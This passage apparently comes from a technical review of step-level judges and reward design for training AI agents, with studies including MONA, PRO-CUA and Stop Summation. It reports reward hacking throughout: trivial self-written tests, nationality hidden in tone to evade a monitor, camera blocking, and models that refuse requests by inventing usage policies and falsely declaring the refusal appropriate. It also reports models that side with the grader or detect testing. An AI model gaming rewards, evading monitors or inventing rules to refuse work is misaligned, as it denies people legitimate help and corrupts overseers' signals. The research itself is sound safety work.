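| Distilled 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are nearly identical only because a 5.2-point loss on WebVoyager offsets a 4.7-point gain on DeepShop. An 8-billion-parameter model without this training gave its agent higher rewards, but that agent's actual success rate fell far below that of the other two agents.

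This is encouraging evidence for distillation, but the judge gave only one verdict per run. A judge of single steps would need labels for many more decisions, and it is usually easier to tell whether a run succeeded than whether a particular step helped. Also, the 89.8% figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1, so the small judge could have copied its teacher's errors.

The closest evidence for single steps comes from ToolPRMBench, in which Li and colleagues compared judges' accuracy with their price per call. They used official prices for proprietary models, one hosting company's prices for open-weight models, and the base model's price for each trained judge. Their own 4-billion-parameter judges, only some of which were distilled from a larger model, cost far less per call than the proprietary models and were competitive in accuracy.

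The comparison excludes the cost of labels and training, which matters for a developer who makes few judgments. The price gap between small trained judges and general models has also narrowed. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the proprietary judges in ToolPRMBench, costs $1 per million input tokens, while Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

### A score from the agent's own training

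*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a separate judge by comparing the agent's model with the version that existed before reinforcement learning. If training made an action more likely, that action probably tended to earn reward.

They call the resulting score progress advantage:

A(s, a) = β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

π is the model after reinforcement learning, and π_ref is the reference model that training started from. β is a constant that sets how strongly training penalized the model for moving away from the reference.

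The formula follows from the training objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus this penalty. The best model under this objective satisfies

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

so it raises the probability of each action by an amount that depends on the action's advantage. Taking logarithms gives the score. (The penalty also counts in this advantage, so V(s) is slightly different from the plain average of Q.)

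Suppose training raised the refund agent's probability of looking up the order first from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowered its probability of refusing at once from 0.30 to 0.15. With β = 1, looking up the order scores log 4 = 1.39 and refusing scores log 0.5 = −0.69.

Earlier work used the same ratio to recover a step's reward, which works only if the environment's replies are predictable. Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio still gives the advantage when the replies are unpredictable, because the advantage averages over possible replies. In principle, the ticket search would therefore get the same score whether or not it found anything.

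The method requires no written critiques. The agent's model produces one set of probabilities during the run, and the reference model only has to read the run once, which is 200,000 tokens in the example. But the developer needs the weights or token probabilities of both models and enough memory to run the reference model.

### How well progress advantage works

Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts on four sets of agent tasks. The table shows average success rates:

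| Method of choosing | Gemma4-4B as agent | Qwen3.5-9B as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| One attempt without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect judge | 45.4% | 67.5% |

ThinkPRM was trained on mathematics and did hardly better than a random choice, so it is a weak baseline. With Gemma, nearly all of progress advantage's lead over ThinkPRM comes from airline customer service, where it scored 48% to ThinkPRM's 28% on only 50 tasks. Compared with a single attempt made without random sampling, progress advantage did better on airline and shopping tasks, no better on the tool-calling tasks in BFCL, and worse on AgentDojo, another set of tool-use tasks.

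Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a prompted judge, was a stronger baseline. The next test measured how often each method scored a successful customer-service run above a failed one, averaged over four agents. Progress advantage led 78% to 64% on airline tasks, but Sonnet led 82% to 69% on retail tasks. The retail set is more than twice as large, so progress advantage did not do better overall in this test, though it takes much less compute.

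The formula gives a score for each token, and the developer must combine these into a score for a step or a run. An average prevents long messages from scoring higher just because they are long, while a minimum picks out the worst moment. Oh and colleagues chose the best rule for each task, which probably makes their results look somewhat better than they should, but they report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods they compared.

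The exact formula also assumes that training reached the best possible model and that the developer has the true reference, an intermediate version that companies rarely release. Oh and colleagues therefore mostly used the base model instead. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, they used the score to choose one of 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions. The chosen attempt succeeded every time when they used the true reference, but using the base model was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. Blending the weights of the base and final models closed about 60% of the gap.

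Many training methods omit the explicit penalty and only limit how far each update can move the model. Oh and colleagues argue that this limit has a similar effect to the penalty. But many small updates can still move a model far from its reference, so the formula is at best an approximation for these methods.

Progress advantage also reflects whatever the original training rewarded. If that training favored confident answers, a confident misreading of the delivery date could score well, and the developer can't correct this by adding the shop's rules to a rubric. Progress advantage is therefore a poor source of overseer approval. It also adds little as a reward for training the same agent further, because it only reflects what the agent has already learned.

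This scoring method may be more useful for monitoring other agents. Gemma4-4B and its reference model scored airline runs by Qwen3.5-9B and ranked a successful run above a failed one 75% of the time. A developer could use a small open-weight pair like this to monitor an agent whose probabilities are unavailable.

### What suits training and what suits live search

Training requires scores for very many runs. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 runs. If each had 100 steps, judging every step with Fable 5.2 at full price would cost about $4.6 million.

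Training can often wait until a run is over, so the judge can score all the steps in a single pass. Waiting also allows batch processing, for which Anthropic charges half price. Together, the single pass and the batch discount would reduce the bill to about $151,000 with Fable 5.2 or $9,500 with Haiku 5.5. Developers who don't want the judge to use hindsight can still show it only the steps up to the one it is scoring. Anthropic allows them to combine the batch discount with caching, which would bring the cost of judging every step separately to about $4 per run.

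The waiting time limits how useful these discounts are. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of eligible jobs that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. Yang and colleagues' first training stage had 90 rounds, each requiring scores before the model could be updated. Waiting eight hours per round would add 30 days. Delayed jobs are better suited to labeling a fixed set of runs, such as the examples for a distilled judge.

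In live search, the agent can't act until the judge has compared the candidates, so judging the whole run in a single pass at the end won't work. If each judgment takes ten seconds, a 100-step run takes about 17 minutes longer, even with all the candidates scored in parallel. Caching, a small trained judge and progress advantage all suit this setting. A developer can also use one judge for both training and live search, which spreads the cost of building it over both. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, with a rubric-based judge that rewards intermediate steps during training and then guides the search when the agent is in use.

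## What happens when an agent is trained against the judge

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of steps, written by agents that never trained on the judge's scores. Training an agent on those scores changes the steps the judge has to assess, because the agent produces more of whatever the judge rates highly, including any bad steps the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of good steps and wrongly approves 5% of bad ones. At first, 200 of every 1,000 steps the refund agent takes are bad, and the judge approves 10 of these. All 10 are of the same kind: the agent writes that it has verified the delivery date without opening the order. Such a step always earns a reward of 1, while a good step earns 0.95 on average and is harder to get right. Training therefore favors the false claim, and the mix of steps might change like this:

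| Out of 1,000 steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps | 800 | 500 |
| Bad steps that the judge rejects | 190 | 0 |
| Bad steps that the judge approves | 10 | 500 |
| Approved steps | 770 | 975 |
| Share of approved steps that are bad | 1.3% | 51% |
| Judge's accuracy on these steps | 95% | 47.5% |

The judge is the same in both columns and would still score 95% on the original benchmark. The average reward rises from 0.77 to 0.98, so the training chart shows steady improvement even though the agent gets worse.

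Search puts less pressure on the judge, because it can only select from what the agent already proposes.

### Adding up step scores

The damage also depends on how the developer combines the step scores. The next table compares three refund runs. The first has four good steps. The second has the same four steps plus six needless searches, which the judge scores at 0.8 each. The third has nine good steps and one wrong refusal.

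| Run | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 × 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| Padded | 4 × 0.9, 6 × 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| One bad step | 9 × 0.9, 1 × 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores ranks the short run last, so an agent trained on the sum learns to add easy steps. Averaging the scores removes most of this incentive, but the wrong refusal barely lowers the average. Multiplying them penalizes every extra step, even a useful one. Taking the minimum penalizes the wrong refusal and doesn't reward padding.

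Summing the scores is less of a problem if they are accurate advantages, because a needless search then adds 0. But most judges score correctness or step value instead.

### Taking the minimum instead

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum and the minimum in training. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter classifier PRM trained on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a good result for a classifier. When it was used to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

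When the same judge's scores were summed in training, the solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before training. The judge gave high scores to steps that planned the work and low scores to flawed attempts at a solution, so the solver learned to plan without solving anything.

With the minimum, each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting each score rᵢ before the usual sum:

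rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

T is a small constant that controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 add up to about 0.1 after reweighting.

This kept training stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests, using the best checkpoint from each training run:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
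|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.5% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers only | 40.6% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| Judge only, minimum | 40.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Judge, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 43.3% | 47.6% | 53.3% |

Training with the judge alone worked about as well as checking every final answer, and the solver reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in roughly 30% as many updates. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems helped all three solvers. The 4-point gain in the last column is fragile, though, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The average gain on the other four tests was 0.6 points.

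Using the minimum step score as the reward delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. At about update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to give replies with almost no content, which could still score well. Using the minimum may even encourage such replies, since a run with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

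Taking the minimum also works less well for agents than for solvers. In the refund run, the worst step is step 3, where the agent misreads the date. The agent's correction in step 4 comes after the worst step, so it would get a return of 0, and the agent would have no incentive to repair its mistakes.

### What MONA's experiments tested

MONA avoids the problem of combining scores by training each step only on its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

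In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A prompted copy of the same model supplied the approval by scoring whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The agent earned reward for code that passed its own tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned any list unchanged. With MONA, the test-writing step got no reward when the code later passed the tests, so the agent had no reason to make them easy. The agent trained with MONA received less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

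In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A prompted model penalized summaries that mentioned nationality.

The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. MONA's agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward and the results barely changed, so this environment mainly tests MONA's shorter horizon, not the quality of the judge.

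The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for reward. Approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, so no language model was involved. In the released data, according to Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs.

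Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't only keep it from discovering the trick.

### Imperfect approval and lost performance

MONA still worked in the programming environment even though the approval ignored test coverage. In the grid, a somewhat longer horizon could make up for noisy approval, but too long a horizon brought back the trick.

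In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result to score the summary. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. This is direct evidence against using rollouts as overseer approval, though the task had only two steps.

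MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. For example, the programming agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

The performance cost depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next situation. MONA then learns to choose

argmaxₐ Q_expert(s, a)

which is the best action now if the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimization. But it can miss plans that pay off only if the agent continues in a way the expert wouldn't.

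Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with a learned one, which subtracts the predicted chance of cheating from the predicted chance of intended behavior. The best version never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the learned approval prevents cheating or that it greatly reduces performance.

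### Training web agents on a prompted judge

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, trained agents on live websites with a method close to MONA's. The process repeats ten times:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks, and the system keeps the situations it reached in the runs it finished, including failed ones.
2. In each situation, the agent proposes several actions without carrying them out.
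3. A prompted judge sees the task, the history and a screenshot with the action's target marked, and labels each proposal useful or not.
4. GRPO makes the approved proposals more likely, with no reward from later steps.

The judge never sees an action's outcome, as MONA requires, but the researchers chose this design mainly because running every proposal in a browser would be slow and expensive.

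These are the success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Reward for matching actions in successful runs | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

PRO-CUA did best on two of the three benchmarks at this size and on all three with an 8-billion-parameter agent. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes alone, so the gain over outcome-only reward is unknown. Both baselines use outcomes only to select successful runs to learn from.

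Most of the gain on WebVoyager probably comes from learning from failed runs. When the judge scored only situations from successful runs, the agent reached 36.6%, about 2 points above the matching rule. The full method, which also learns from failures, scored about 6 points higher than that.

The choice of judge made little difference in that smaller test. The agent reached 36.6% with Qwen3-VL-4B, a judge no larger than itself, and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini, although Qwen3-VL-4B approved over 70% of actions on average and GPT-5-mini about 50%. Because GRPO only compares proposals within a group, equal leniency toward all of them doesn't change their ranking.

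He, Yang and colleagues argue that training tolerates a judge's errors better than search does, because in search a single wrong preference immediately determines what the agent does. This is true of random errors, which average out over many updates, but a consistent preference for one kind of bad action accumulates. Ten rounds of training may have been too few to reveal such a preference.

### Training a mathematics solver without inflating its reward

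*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison with outcome-only reward that PRO-CUA lacks. It uses Qwen3-32B as the judge, prompted to write an assessment of each step in a solver's chain of thought. The judge looks for places where the solver identifies its own mistake and traces the mistake back to its source, which is easier than solving the problem.

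Two safeguards limit over-optimization. First, the system merges neighboring steps with the same label into one unit, so repeating an approved kind of step earns nothing extra. Second, the judge's scores can't raise a step's credit above what the outcome alone would give a correct solution:

| Part of the solution | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, sound step | A |
| Correct solution, mistaken step | A − α × p |
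| Wrong solution, step used in the final answer | A |
| Wrong solution, any other step | 0 |

A is the advantage from the outcome alone, p is the share of the solver's attempts at this problem that succeeded, and α is a constant. The penalty for mistakes is small on hard problems, where the solver still needs to try things out. A is negative in a wrong solution, so the judge can exempt a step from blame but can't give it positive credit.

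Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows:

| Solver | No training | Outcome only | Outcome and step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1% | 49.6% (850 updates) | 50.1% (140 updates) |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8% | 65.3% (400 updates) | 67.2% (214 updates) |

The gains of 0.5 and 1.9 points are small, so speed is the more interesting result. But training took more computation than the number of updates suggests, because the system discarded solutions for which the judge produced no step rewards, and each remaining solution needed several calls to a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers also picked the 140-update checkpoint partly by its test results.

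Replacing the judge with Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-12B changed the smaller solver's average on four of the tests by at most about half a point. As in PRO-CUA, a weaker prompted judge was nearly as good. Here the final answer also limited the harm the judge's mistakes could do.

### Comparing kinds of judge under the same training

Few studies train the same agent against different kinds of judge, and none of the experiments above compares prompted, critique-writing and classifier judges of steps under the same optimization. The closest evidence comes from judges that score whole answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the quality standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its 0–9 scores. Some judges gave a score directly, much like a classifier, while others reasoned first. The researchers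 then trained three small models on the judges' scores.

After fine-tuning, direct judges and reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed test, but training models against them had very different results. When models were trained against direct judges, even one with 14 billion parameters, their rewards kept rising while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. Adding a written list of criteria for each request did not solve this. When models were trained against reasoning judges, including one with only 4 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose to a high level. Models trained against judges that reasoned for longer scored higher.

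The models got those high scores by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. They did this even though the judge's prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to refuse the refund, cite a shop rule that doesn't exist, and report that it had followed the rules.

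The reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which Liu and colleagues found was essential to the result. Learning this way probably also passed on the larger model's blind spots. Reasoning therefore made the judges closer copies of the standard, but didn't necessarily make them hard to fool.

### Models that side with the grader

An agent may learn a general strategy of finding out what its grader rewards and doing that, rather than just learning a few overrated steps. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders value honesty. In the other copy's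 documents, these preferences are reversed.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferred coding style also rose on average. Preferences between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

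The experiment didn't use step judges or include the safety training that released models get. It still matters for anyone who trains an agent on a judge's scores. An agent that behaves well because it expects the judge to reward honesty may stop behaving well when it expects a different judge or no judge.

### Refreshing the judge, adding outcomes and checking with another judge

One way to counter over-optimization is to retrain the judge on the agent's new steps. The labels for these steps can't come from the old judge, which would approve the same steps again. In the example at the start of the section, a sample of 200 approved steps would contain about 3 bad ones before the agent is trained and about 103 afterwards, so even a small human check would reveal the problem.

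Cheng and colleagues recommend alternating between training the judge and the solver but leave this to future work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. Refreshing the judge also does little to stop a model from tailoring its answers to its grader, since the model can learn what the new judge rewards.

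Mixing in outcome rewards has better experimental support, because it helped all three of Cheng and colleagues' solvers. But it works only as well as the outcome check. In another of their experiments, which doubled the judge's scores, the solver began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

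Outcome rewards that give credit to earlier steps also conflict with MONA, because they restore the incentive for multi-step tricks. A developer using MONA can instead measure outcomes without training on them, and stop training when outcomes fall while the judge's scores rise. That comparison revealed the failure at update 270 in Cheng and colleagues' judge-only training.

The last reply is to evaluate the agent with a different judge. He, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether each web task had succeeded, although it is closely related to GPT-5-mini, one of their two training judges. A larger model or one from a different company isn't necessarily independent either. The invented usage policies also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, and gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in a creative writing test.

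A model may also notice that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 saw conflicting preferences from a user and a grader, decided the conflict was a test, and sided with the user. For the refund agent, the payment record is a better check than another model's opinion, as long as the agent can't edit that record.
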